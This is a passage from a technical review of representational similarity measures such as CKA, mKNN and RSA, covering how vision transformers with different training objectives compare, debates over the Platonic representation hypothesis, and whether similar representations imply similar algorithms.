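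The four main models were a supervised ViT-L, the largest DINOv2, ConvNeXt (a supervised convolutional network) and iGPT, a transformer that learns to predict an image pixel by pixel. Early, middle and late layers generally best matched layers at the same stage in the other models. DINOv3 models of different sizes showed the same pattern.

iGPT was the exception. All its layers were within 0.15 of one another, and a given layer of another model predicted every iGPT layer about equally well. The best matches to iGPT were generally early layers of the other models. Its nearest neighbours depended strongly on colour and texture throughout, and came closest to human labels in the middle layers.

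Unlike CKA, the score also depends on which model is used to predict the other. The late layer of DINOv2 predicted the supervised ViT's neighbours with a score of 0.4 or lower, while the reverse direction gave about 0.6. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2 retains information that the supervised model discards. To test whether this includes edge density, warmth of colour and texture, they grouped images by these properties and counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours were in the same group. In early layers the share was above 48% for every model, compared with 15% by chance. It fell in the late layers of the supervised models but remained high in DINOv2.

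This is consistent with the training objectives, since a classifier can ignore colour when colour does not help identify the class. But DINOv2 also has almost four times as many parameters as the supervised ViT and was trained on different images. Its later layers also contain high-norm tokens, which could affect neighbours if the rows include patches. The asymmetry is between two particular models, and its cause is unknown.

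The match by relative depth is also fairly coarse. It means that models move from simple to more abstract groupings in a similar order, but not necessarily at the same blocks. This is compatible with Shekhar and colleagues' finding that a quarter of MAE corresponds to half of DINO.

### Where the objective is not the only difference

The table lists what varies along with the objective in each comparison.

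| Study | Models | What was compared | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekhar and colleagues | MoCo-v3, DINO, MAE (ViT-B/16) | all layers, by type | length of training, alterations to images |
| Walmer and colleagues | supervised, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, BEiT (ViT-B/16) | last layer across models; all layers within each | also the training data of CLIP and the supervised model |
| Xie and colleagues | DeiT, MoCo-v3, SimMIM (ViT-B) | feature maps within each model | training recipe |
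| Gao and colleagues | DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, SimMIM, MaskFeat (ViT-Tiny) | every block against a supervised model | alterations to images; training length of the supervised model |
| Mahaut and Baroni | supervised ViT-L, DINOv2, iGPT, ConvNeXt | neighbours in all layers | data, size and, in part, architecture |

Training data matter most for Walmer and colleagues' findings about CLIP and the supervised model because these two, unlike the other four models, were not trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Raghu and colleagues trained supervised ViTs on different amounts of data from JFT-300M. With 3% of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of a model trained on the whole set, but the upper layers needed much more data to match. That 3% is about nine million images, seven times the size of ImageNet-1k. A last-layer comparison is therefore especially likely to reflect differences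 in training data.

Comparisons on the same images avoid this problem but still don't separate the objective from its usual training recipe. In Shekhar and colleagues' study, MAE trained for 800 epochs with only random crops as augmentation, while MoCo-v3 and DINO trained for 300 epochs with flips, blurring and colour changes as well as crops. Shekhar and colleagues also trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from each model's features. It produced objects facing either way from DINO and MoCo-v3 features, but preserved the original direction from MAE features.

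They attribute this to the objective, and a joint-embedding loss does reward a network for ignoring whatever differs between two views. But the network learns to ignore the difference between left and right only if the augmentations include horizontal flips. Training MoCo-v3 without flips and recomputing its CKA with MAE would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the augmentations. Comparing two DINO runs with different seeds would provide a baseline for the divergence between DINO and MoCo-v3 in the last three blocks.

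### The missing scores

No published study appears to have compared ViTs with different objectives layer by layer using SVCCA, Procrustes distance or mKNN. Kapil and Upla used SVCCA on one supervised model, and Wu and colleagues compared model families using Procrustes distance, but only at a layer near the output. The closest case uses information imbalance, but this metric uses the full rank of only the nearest neighbour, so its values can't be converted into mKNN.

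Because of this gap, a very bright region in a CKA heatmap of DINO and MoCo-v3, or of two SimMIM layers, could come from a few strong shared directions even if the representations differ in all the others, as in the two-cluster example.

Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on translation transformers showed that the choice of similarity score also affects which layers appear to correspond. The finding that a quarter of MAE's layers correspond to half of DINO's is based only on linear CKA. Repeating the comparison with an RBF kernel and with Procrustes distance would require no new training, because the models are public.

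## Surveys of many models and many image sets

The layer-by-layer studies compared a few models at a time, mostly on ImageNet photographs. Surveys compare dozens of models, usually with less detail about individual layers. They can test whether a similarity measured on one set of images holds on another, and whether models become more alike as they get better.

### The same 64 models on 23 image sets

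*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compares 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image sets. Thirty of the models are supervised, 20 are self-supervised and 14 were trained on images with text. By architecture, 40 are transformers and 24 are convolutional networks. The image sets are of four types. Multi-domain sets, such as ImageNet, contain many kinds of object, and single-domain sets contain one kind, such as flowers, pets or aircraft. Specialised sets contain satellite or medical images, and a small structured group includes textures and facial expressions.

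Their procedure tests whether the same pairs of models come out as similar on different images:

1. On one image set, take a vector for each image from near the end of each model (for ViTs, the CLS token after the final normalisation).
2. Compute linear CKA for every pair of models. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs.
3. Do the same on a second image set, which gives another list of 2,016 scores in the same order.
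4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

The 23 image sets give 253 such correlations, with a mean of 0.756 and a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs therefore largely carries over to new images, although a correlation of 0.756 leaves about 43% of the variance in one image set's scores unexplained by the other's. The correlation would still be 1 if every CKA halved from one image set to the next, so a particular value, such as a CKA of 0.6, may not carry over.

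Pairs of models with a middling average CKA varied most between image sets, while very similar and very dissimilar pairs varied little. CKA can't exceed 1, so it has less room to vary near the top, but the pattern became clearer when Ciernik and colleagues stretched the upper end of the scale. A middling CKA from one image set is therefore the least likely to hold on another.

Multi-domain image sets mostly gave similar rankings, but aircraft photographs, retinal scans and tissue slides gave rankings that matched few others. ImageNet's rankings were less inconsistent than these, but they still differed from those of other sets, especially the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This matters because most ViT comparisons use ImageNet alone.

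To test how many images CKA needs, Ciernik and colleagues drew between 1 and 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Linear CKA stabilized at 10,000 images in total, while RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 needed 30,000. They used these numbers as upper limits for the large image sets, but some sets were much smaller. The standard training split of Flowers, for example, has only about 1,000 images. Without debiasing, two unrelated ViT-B layers could have a CKA of up to 0.43 by chance with that few images, so some of the variation between image sets may come from their size.

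### Similarity and consistency by objective

Image-text models were the most similar to each other. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarities kept nearly the same order from one image set to the next. Among pairs that shared an objective, supervised models had the least consistent similarities across image sets. For instance, a group of them had high similarity on photographs of pets but low similarity on ImageNet. Pairs of one supervised model and one image-text model were the least consistent overall.

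Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so its similarity to other models depends on whether those categories appear in the images. They also mention another possible explanation, that the self-supervised group is very mixed. It includes DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, but also older ResNet-50 models that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles or to recognise how far an image had been rotated.

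A mixed group can produce higher correlations by itself. Suppose each pair of models has a stable similarity plus a change specific to the image set. If the stable values have standard deviation *s* and the changes have standard deviation *c*, the correlation between two image sets is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+c^2}$$

With *c* = 0.1, a mixed group with *s* = 0.2 has a correlation of 0.8, while a more uniform group with *s* = 0.1 has a correlation of 0.5, even though both groups change equally between image sets. Comparing the size of the changes directly would help separate the two explanations.

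Differences in training data also complicate the comparison of objectives. None of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, and only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, which contain billions of captioned images. The high similarity among image-text models could therefore come from the captions, the amount of data, or both. Data differences affect the comparison between supervised and self-supervised models less, because 21 of the 30 supervised models and 16 of the 20 self-supervised models were trained on ImageNet-1k.

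As a partial control, Ciernik and colleagues chose six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-L for each of the three kinds of training, and compared each with all the others. For every reference model, similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent. Architecture and size are therefore unlikely causes, but the comparison doesn't control for training data, because the self-supervised ViT-L was DINOv2, which had a much larger training set.

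Another test varied the training data and held the objective fixed. Four convolutional networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images, had more consistent similarities than the same four architectures trained on ImageNet. Training data can therefore affect consistency too, although four models give only six pairs to compare.

On maps that place similar models close together, most models clustered by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture. Wu and colleagues' separability test did distinguish architectures among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, so differences in training data may have hidden the effect of architecture here.

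The training objective remained the main influence on consistency when similarity was measured with RSA or RBF CKA. The narrow RBF kernel reversed one ranking, however, making supervised pairs more consistent than image-text pairs. Training on labels may teach models the fine distinctions that a narrow kernel measures. With the narrow kernel, but not the linear one, models trained on the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k were more consistent than those trained on 1,000 classes, which supports this explanation.

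### Similarity and differences in accuracy

If similar representations support similar performance, pairs of models with a high CKA should differ little in accuracy. Ciernik and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on each model's features for every image set. The correlation was generally strong on single-domain sets, except for house numbers. It was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA. It varied widely across the other multi-domain sets and was low on the specialised sets.

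Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models can classify ImageNet photographs in several ways, because backgrounds and other context also help identify the object, whereas flowers can be told apart in fewer ways, so accurate models have to use similar features. They did not measure how much context each image set contains. However, CIFAR's low resolution and Pascal VOC's tight crops remove context, and both sets behaved more like single-domain ones, which would fit this explanation.

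A difference in accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Two models can each be right on 80% of the images but make their mistakes on entirely different ones, and so disagree on 40% of the images.

### Choosing images to change the score

A competition in 2026 tested how much the choice of images can change CKA scores. *The Re-Align Hackathon*, from the Re-Align Workshop, describes two tracks. In one, entrants had to find the 1,000 images that made a collection of vision models differ most, choosing from ImageNet's validation set and ObjectNet, another set of object photographs. In the other, they had to find the 20 models with the most similar representations.

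*Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in both tracks, used only images of dog breeds to make the models differ. It argues that CKA on a varied image set mostly measures agreement about categories, which any competent classifier will show, and reveals little about agreement on individual images.

The effect can be calculated for two models that place the categories identically but arrange the images within each category in unrelated ways. Let *B* be the variance between categories and *W* the variance within them, with participation ratios $P_B$ and $P_W$. If the two kinds of variation occupy separate directions in each model, then apart from chance correlations

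$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{B^2/P_B}{B^2/P_B+W^2/P_W}$$

If half of the variance lies between categories, with $P_B=20$ and $P_W=100$, CKA is 0.83 even though the models share only half of their variance. On images from a single category, CKA would be close to zero, and both scores are correct for the images used.

*Dogs aren't Cars* overstates its result by describing the categorical signal as entirely removed. Breeds are also categories, so two models that recognise them would still share some structure on these images. The entry's goal was also to find the lowest similarity, so its result shows how far the score can fall, not what a typical set of fine-grained images would give.

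In the other track, the lowest-capacity models were the most similar. The Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports* also notes that small convolutional networks, not ViTs, gave the highest alignment. *Dogs aren't Cars* interprets this as small networks lacking the capacity to represent more than category information. Another possibility is that small networks put more of their variance into a few strong directions, which would raise CKA even if their weaker directions differed.

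Image sets can also contain confounds, where two properties of the images vary together. If all the animals in a set stand on grass and all the vehicles on roads, a model that uses shape and one that uses background colour will group the images alike. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic et al., 2024) shows by simulation that such confounds can produce high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. The paper recommends altering the images to break the link, for instance by putting the animals on roads.

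### The claim that better models converge

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their most relevant evidence for ViTs comes from 78 vision models, including classifiers, contrastive models, MAE and CLIP. They grouped the models by average performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks and computed mKNN between the models in each group on scene photographs from Places365. Models in the better-performing groups shared more neighbours.

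This agrees with the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate performance as the cause. Better models may also share more of their training data or come from fewer families, and either would make them more alike. Ciernik and colleagues also found that the relation between performance and similarity depends on the images, but they used CKA and the difference in accuracy between two models, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

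Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. Fewer representations are suitable for a network that must solve many tasks. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which further limits the possible representations.

They also work out an idealised case. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations that tend to occur together. With enough data and capacity, under some further conditions, it learns vectors whose inner products satisfy

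$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

The right-hand side is a constant plus a measure of how much more often the two observations occur together than by chance. Two such learners trained on the same world would have the same Gram matrix up to that constant, which centring removes, so their CKA would be 1. The argument depends on every observation capturing the underlying event completely, but photographs and captions don't. It also covers only one kind of contrastive loss, so it doesn't imply that MAE and DINO would converge.

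Most of the later debate concerns a different experiment by Huh and colleagues, which compares vision models with language models. The vision models receive 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models receive their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but mKNN reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 common neighbours out of 10, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

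### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 ViTs, which included supervised models, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. They calibrated the highest score over all layer pairs by shuffling the images. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
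|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

All 204 pairs join a vision model to a language model, so these results are only indirect evidence about comparisons between two ViTs. Two ViTs receive the same pixels, while a language model receives a caption that omits most of what the image shows. The correlations also describe what happens as the language model improves, not when a ViT's training objective changes.

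Gröger and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent convergence in CKA and Procrustes came from wider layers and from searching over more layers. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seem to share neighbours but not distances. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one but compatible with it, because representations with the same distances also have the same neighbours.

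*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes part of this evidence. Calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, as it did for the LLaMA-1 models. The same procedure changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 for the BLOOMZ family and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When the comparison used a fixed middle or final layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Convergence in CKA therefore remains an open question.

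These trends are fragile in other ways too. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically convincing. The trends also depend on preprocessing, even for mKNN, which resists inflation by width. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before scaling each vector to unit length. With this limit, the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models had size trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after the chance level was subtracted. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

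### How *k* and the number of images change mKNN

mKNN depends only on which images belong to each set of *k* neighbours, so with *k* = 10 a neighbour that drops from tenth place to eleventh costs as much as one that drops to last place.

With *k* fixed at 10, a larger image set tests whether models agree on finer distinctions, because an image has to be closer to count as a neighbour. In a set of 1,000 varied photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a spaniel may include dogs of any breed, while in a set of a million they may all be spaniels in the same pose.

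Two artificial models show the size of the effect. They agree completely on 100 equally common categories and on nothing else. With 1,000 images, each image has nine others from its own category, and all nine are among its ten nearest neighbours in both models. With 10,000 images, each image has 99 others from its category, and the ten nearest of these differ between the models. The table leaves out the small contribution from neighbours outside the category.

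| Number of images | mKNN, *k* = 10 | mKNN, *k* = 1% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

The models are the same in every row. With *k* = 10, the score falls as the image sets grow because larger sets reveal disagreement that already existed between the models. With *k* at 1% of the set, the score stays high because it measures only whether the models agree on categories.

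*Back into Plato's Cave* found a similar pattern in real models. It kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection searched for neighbours. Between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 in a gallery of 1,024 to 0.008 in one of 15 million, but mKNN stayed stable when *k* was 1% of the gallery. At a million items, better language models no longer aligned more closely with DINOv2 when *k* was 10, but they still did when *k* was 1% of the gallery.

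*Back into Plato's Cave* argues that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues report is really agreement on broad categories, because their neighbourhoods of 10 in 1,024 cover about 1% of the set. The same reservation applies to Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision models, which used *k* = 10 on 1,000 images from Places365. That dataset has 365 kinds of scene, so if the images were spread evenly, each had fewer than two others of its own kind, and most of its ten neighbours showed other kinds of scene.

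In large galleries, pairs of vision models did much better. For pairs within one medium, such as DINOv2 with CLIP's image encoder or two language models, mKNN stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in galleries of 1 million and 15 million. So two ViTs with different objectives can agree on fairly fine distinctions, although DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in training data.

*From Plato to Aristotle* measured the decline in the score with *k* = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs and fitted a power law, in which the score is proportional to the number of images raised to some exponent. This exponent determines the values in the last column.

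| Pair | Median exponent | Share of the score left with 64 times as many images |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, two random seeds | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | 1.6% |

For two vision models, moving from 1,000 to 10,000 images would lower the mKNN score by about 38%, so two studies can report quite different scores for the same ViTs only because one used more images. Scores are easier to compare when the ratio of *k* to the number of images is the same. With that ratio fixed, median scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by at most 4%, though *k* = 1 gave differences of up to 19%.

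The two papers' results for vision models are not fully consistent. If an exponent of −0.21 held from 1,024 images to 15 million, even a perfect score would fall to 0.13, well below the 0.35 that *Back into Plato's Cave* measured. The decline may level off in larger sets, or differences between the papers' models and images may explain the discrepancy.

*Back into Plato's Cave* attributes the fall for vision and language models to a real difference in fine structure, while *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of it to the change of scale. As the artificial example shows, both explanations can be true, because a larger set changes the scale of the test and the models may disagree at the new scale.

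Other scores also suggest that the shared structure is coarse. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, the CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level found between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Two vision models from different families, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had an RSA of about 0.82, although they share most of their training objective.

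### Neighbours, order and distances

Studies disagree about convergence partly because their scores compare different properties. *From Plato to Aristotle* arranges these properties in a lattice, a partial order in which a stronger form of agreement implies the weaker ones below it. The table shows four of these properties.

| What the models must agree on | Score that depends on it | What the score ignores |
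|---|---|---|
| Which images are each image's *k* nearest | mKNN | order within the set, all distances, all other images |
| Which links form the shortest network joining all images | spanning-tree overlap | the lengths of the links |
| The order of all distances between images | RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation | the size of the differences |
| All distances, up to one common scale | linear CKA | the overall scale |

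Perfect agreement on all distances implies perfect agreement on everything above it in the table. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on the spanning tree do not imply each other. These implications hold only for perfect agreement, not for high scores below 1. In the two-cluster example, CKA was 0.9996 but mKNN was 0.02.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* used the spanning tree to question the emphasis on local neighbourhoods. The paper treats the tree as a global structure because it connects every image. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the overlap between the two models' trees rose with model size after calibration and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. The paper concludes that the models share relations at both local and global scales but do not share distances.

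To test distances, it gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two distances after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. The neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value at $\tau=1$ and 5.8% at $\tau=0.01$. Much of this drop follows from the formula, since at $\tau=0.01$ a mismatch of only 1% reduces the weight to 0.37. The score's rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself.

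The evidence for global structure is weaker than the high correlation suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that a spanning tree always contains the link from each image to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. These links made up about 88% of the shared tree in the pairs it studied. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, overlapped more than chance in most pairs, but there was no established trend in this overlap with model size.

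A change of training objective can separate these kinds of agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves this for a simplified model in which two learners see the same kind of data. One uses InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss in MoCo-v3, and the other uses a spectral contrastive loss. With enough data, if the first learner's squared distance between two inputs is *D*, the second learner's is

$$g(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

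where *t* is a temperature. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so both learners have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive. A moderately low CKA between two objectives could therefore come from a stretching of distances that leaves their order intact.

Even in this simple setting, learners needed a lot of data to agree on the order of distances. With eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly on the full order after about 270 million examples, while 94 did after about 17 billion.

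Nonlinear stretching of distances explains almost none of the mismatch between real vision and language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, using both a straight line and any curve that preserved their order, and the curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. Applying the same fits to DINO and MoCo-v3, or to DINO and MAE, would show whether a low CKA between ViTs reflects a different distance scale or a different arrangement of the images.

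## Tests of whether similar representations mean the same algorithm

Two vision transformers could produce representations with the same distances between images but compute them by different steps. An algorithm here is the series of intermediate computations that leads from an image to an output, whereas a function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. For example, two sorting programs can return the same list even though one swaps neighbouring entries and the other splits the list and merges the sorted halves. Similarly, two networks can compute the same function, or have the same activations in one layer, while using different algorithms.

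### What the activations leave out

SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes and mKNN take only two representation matrices as input, so their scores reach their maximum whenever two networks produce the same matrix at some layer. Different procedures can produce the same matrix on a given set of images, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the networks use the same procedure.

Suppose two models each have one feature, which is 1 if the model detects a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The first model responds to a dog's outline and the second to the texture of fur. The probe images are 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of cars. Every dog has both the outline and the fur, and no car has either, so the two models' features are identical on all 1,000 images and CKA is 1.

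The result changes with images in which the cues conflict, such as a marble statue of a dog or a fur cushion. With 250 images of each of the four combinations of outline and fur, the two features are uncorrelated and CKA is 0. More generally, if each feature is 1 for half of the images and the cues conflict in a share *q* of them, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=(1-2q)^2$$

CKA is 0.96 when the cues conflict in 1% of the images and 0.81 when they conflict in 5%. Such conflicts are rare in ordinary photographs, so a high score on ImageNet is weak evidence that two models use the same cues. If the cues conflict in every image, CKA is 1 again, although the models disagree about all of them, because one feature is then the mirror image of the other and reflections don't change CKA.

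More varied images can reveal that networks use different cues. *Contravariance Theory* argues more generally that a CKA score from a finite set of inputs shows agreement only on those inputs, unless they determine the representations on the whole task. But some differences remain hidden on any set of images, because the networks may differ in the steps before the compared layer or in how later layers use its output.

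Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved that activations alone don't determine how similarly two tasks change the output layer. When a linear output layer learns from an image, the change in its weights depends on the product of the image's activations and the output errors. Two tasks with the same activations but no labels in common therefore change different weights. Their weight changes have a similarity of 0, yet a score computed from activations alone gives these tasks the same result as one task compared with itself. On a ViT-B/16, CKA had a correlation of only 0.43 with the similarity of weight changes. The theorem concerns how a network would change in further training, not the algorithm it already runs. A similar limitation applies to comparing algorithms, because a representation matrix contains no record of how the next layer uses it.

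### Two algorithms for the same sum

Researchers can check this directly in very small networks, because they can work out the networks' algorithms in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap round at 59 as hours do at 12. Each network learns a vector for every number, and these vectors usually lie on circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, a whole number, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where $w=2\pi k/59$.

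Networks with ordinary attention added the two angles by multiplying coordinates, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. Networks whose attention was fixed at a constant averaged the two vectors instead and found which line through the centre the midpoint lay on. This is the pizza algorithm, because the lines cut the circle into slices. For each candidate answer *c*, the two algorithms produce the scores

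$$\text{clock: }\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad \text{pizza: }\bigl|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\bigr|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums (8 and 10). The pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

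| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the number vectors | circles | circles |
| Similarity between the output's gradients for the two inputs | 99% | 33% |
| Spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

After Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the first network's outputs, while the clock formula explained 75%.

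"The Clock and the Pizza" does not report CKA, but it can be calculated for ideal circles. If a clock network and a pizza network use the same frequency, their number vectors have the same Gram matrix and a CKA of 1. The representations differ once the networks combine the two numbers, *a* and *b*. The clock network then has a point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*), and the pizza network has the same point multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Over all pairs of numbers, the CKA between these representations is the square of this factor's mean divided by the mean of its square, which is 8/π², or about 0.81.

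Two clock networks with different frequencies would have a CKA of 0 at both steps, because circles of different frequency are uncorrelated across the 59 numbers. CKA in this task therefore depends far more on the networks' frequencies than on their algorithm.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found a common strategy in networks of both kinds. Neurons with a shared frequency narrow the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. For example, with a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 15, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to those about four away, since 59/15 is 3.93. Combining several groups with different frequencies leaves one candidate. The paper describes this as an approximate version of the Chinese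 remainder theorem, by which the remainders from several divisions identify a number. The networks therefore combine the circles in the same way, although their arithmetic on each circle differs. A claim that two ViTs run the same algorithm also needs to specify the level of description.

### Changing the heatmap and keeping the accuracy

Davari and colleagues tested how much a network's CKA heatmap can change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. They started from a trained network and continued training it with a two-part loss. One part kept the network's outputs close to the original ones, and the other penalised differences between its heatmap and a target heatmap. Whenever validation accuracy fell too far, the procedure reduced the weight of the second part. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a small convolutional network and a ViT with eight blocks.

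| Target heatmap | Convolutional, linear CKA | Convolutional, RBF CKA | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Davari and colleagues showed that the target heatmaps could be arbitrary by producing ones shaped like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, in networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also gave wide ResNets the heatmap of a narrow one, which removed the block pattern typical of wide networks and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images hardly changed. For the small network, it fell from 66.0% to 65.5% at most.

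A heatmap therefore doesn't identify what a network can do. The experiment doesn't show that the altered networks kept the same algorithm, since training changed their weights and may have changed their algorithm too. It also deliberately trained the networks to produce particular heatmaps, while ordinary training includes no term that rewards this. Making all layers dissimilar also lowered the ViT's score by 3.5 points, perhaps because its skip connections link the layers, and lowered the convolutional network's score by 4.2 points with a narrower RBF kernel.

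In a second experiment, which involved no manipulation, Davari and colleagues compared three convolutional networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels, which could only memorise the images, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, whether or not the networks started from the same random weights. But their filters looked very different, and their features were not equally useful for classification when tested with linear probes.

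A likely reason is that all three networks receive the same pixels, and random filters preserve much of the variation in brightness and colour. The effect should be strong at the entrance of a ViT, where the first step is a linear map of each patch. A random linear map roughly preserves distances. If the averaged patches have a participation ratio *P* and each map has *d* random outputs, two untrained maps have a CKA of about

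$$\frac{1}{1+(P+1)/d}$$

With *P* = 20 and *d* = 768, this is 0.97. High similarity between the first layers of DINO and MAE therefore can't count as evidence of shared learning until it is compared with the similarity between untrained ViTs. Debiasing and shuffling don't replace this comparison, because the similarity between untrained networks is real and comes from the images.

### How attention differs between objectives

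Attention maps give some information about an algorithm's steps, because they show which patches each token draws on. Walmer and colleagues measured the average attention distance of every head in their six ViT-B/16 models. For each patch, they averaged the distances to all other patches, weighted by attention and measured as a fraction of the image's side length.

All six models had many long-range attention heads in the first layers, and attention distances were shorter around layers 3 to 6. The models then diverged, and in the last layers the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo-v3 had only long-range heads, while MAE and BEiT had both short-range and long-range heads. A plausible reason is that MAE and BEiT are trained to reconstruct hidden patches, which often resemble their neighbours.

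The CLS token's attention also differed between models, concentrating on the main object in the later layers of DINO and MoCo-v3 but covering more of the image in MAE and BEiT. In all six models, attention separated objects from their background by about layers 3 to 6, but this separation then deteriorated in CLIP and the supervised model.

MAE is the most informative case here because its last-layer patch tokens had high CKA with those of DINO and MoCo-v3, even though its late heads attended over different distances. This suggests that similar final activations can come from different computations, but attention weights alone can't prove it. They omit the values a head moves, and a head whose output is close to zero can have any attention pattern without affecting the result.

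Walmer and colleagues also found that all the models they examined had a mechanism in common. Each had offset heads, which attend to a neighbouring patch in one fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. They identified these heads by centring each patch's attention map on that patch and averaging the maps over 5,000 images. Other heads attended to the patch itself, a surrounding area, or a row or column.

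An offset head can help detect whether one pattern lies directly above another. A convolution does this automatically, but a head that attends equally in all directions can't distinguish above from below. Walmer and colleagues conclude that offset heads are fundamentally necessary for ViTs. The presence of these heads under every objective is good evidence that they are useful, but only an experiment that removes or prevents them could show that they are necessary. They also show that models with dissimilar representations may share parts of an algorithm.

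### Important features with little variance

A feature can be essential to a network's output but contribute almost nothing to a similarity score. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several unrelated properties of the same input through separate outputs. In the simplest case, a network received 32 binary numbers and had to report an easy property, the value of one number, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others was odd.

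The network learned to output both the easy and the hard property perfectly, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still output the easy property without error but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance.

They then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of properties. Two networks that both computed hard odd-or-even properties could appear less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. The ranking was much the same with Euclidean and cosine distances.

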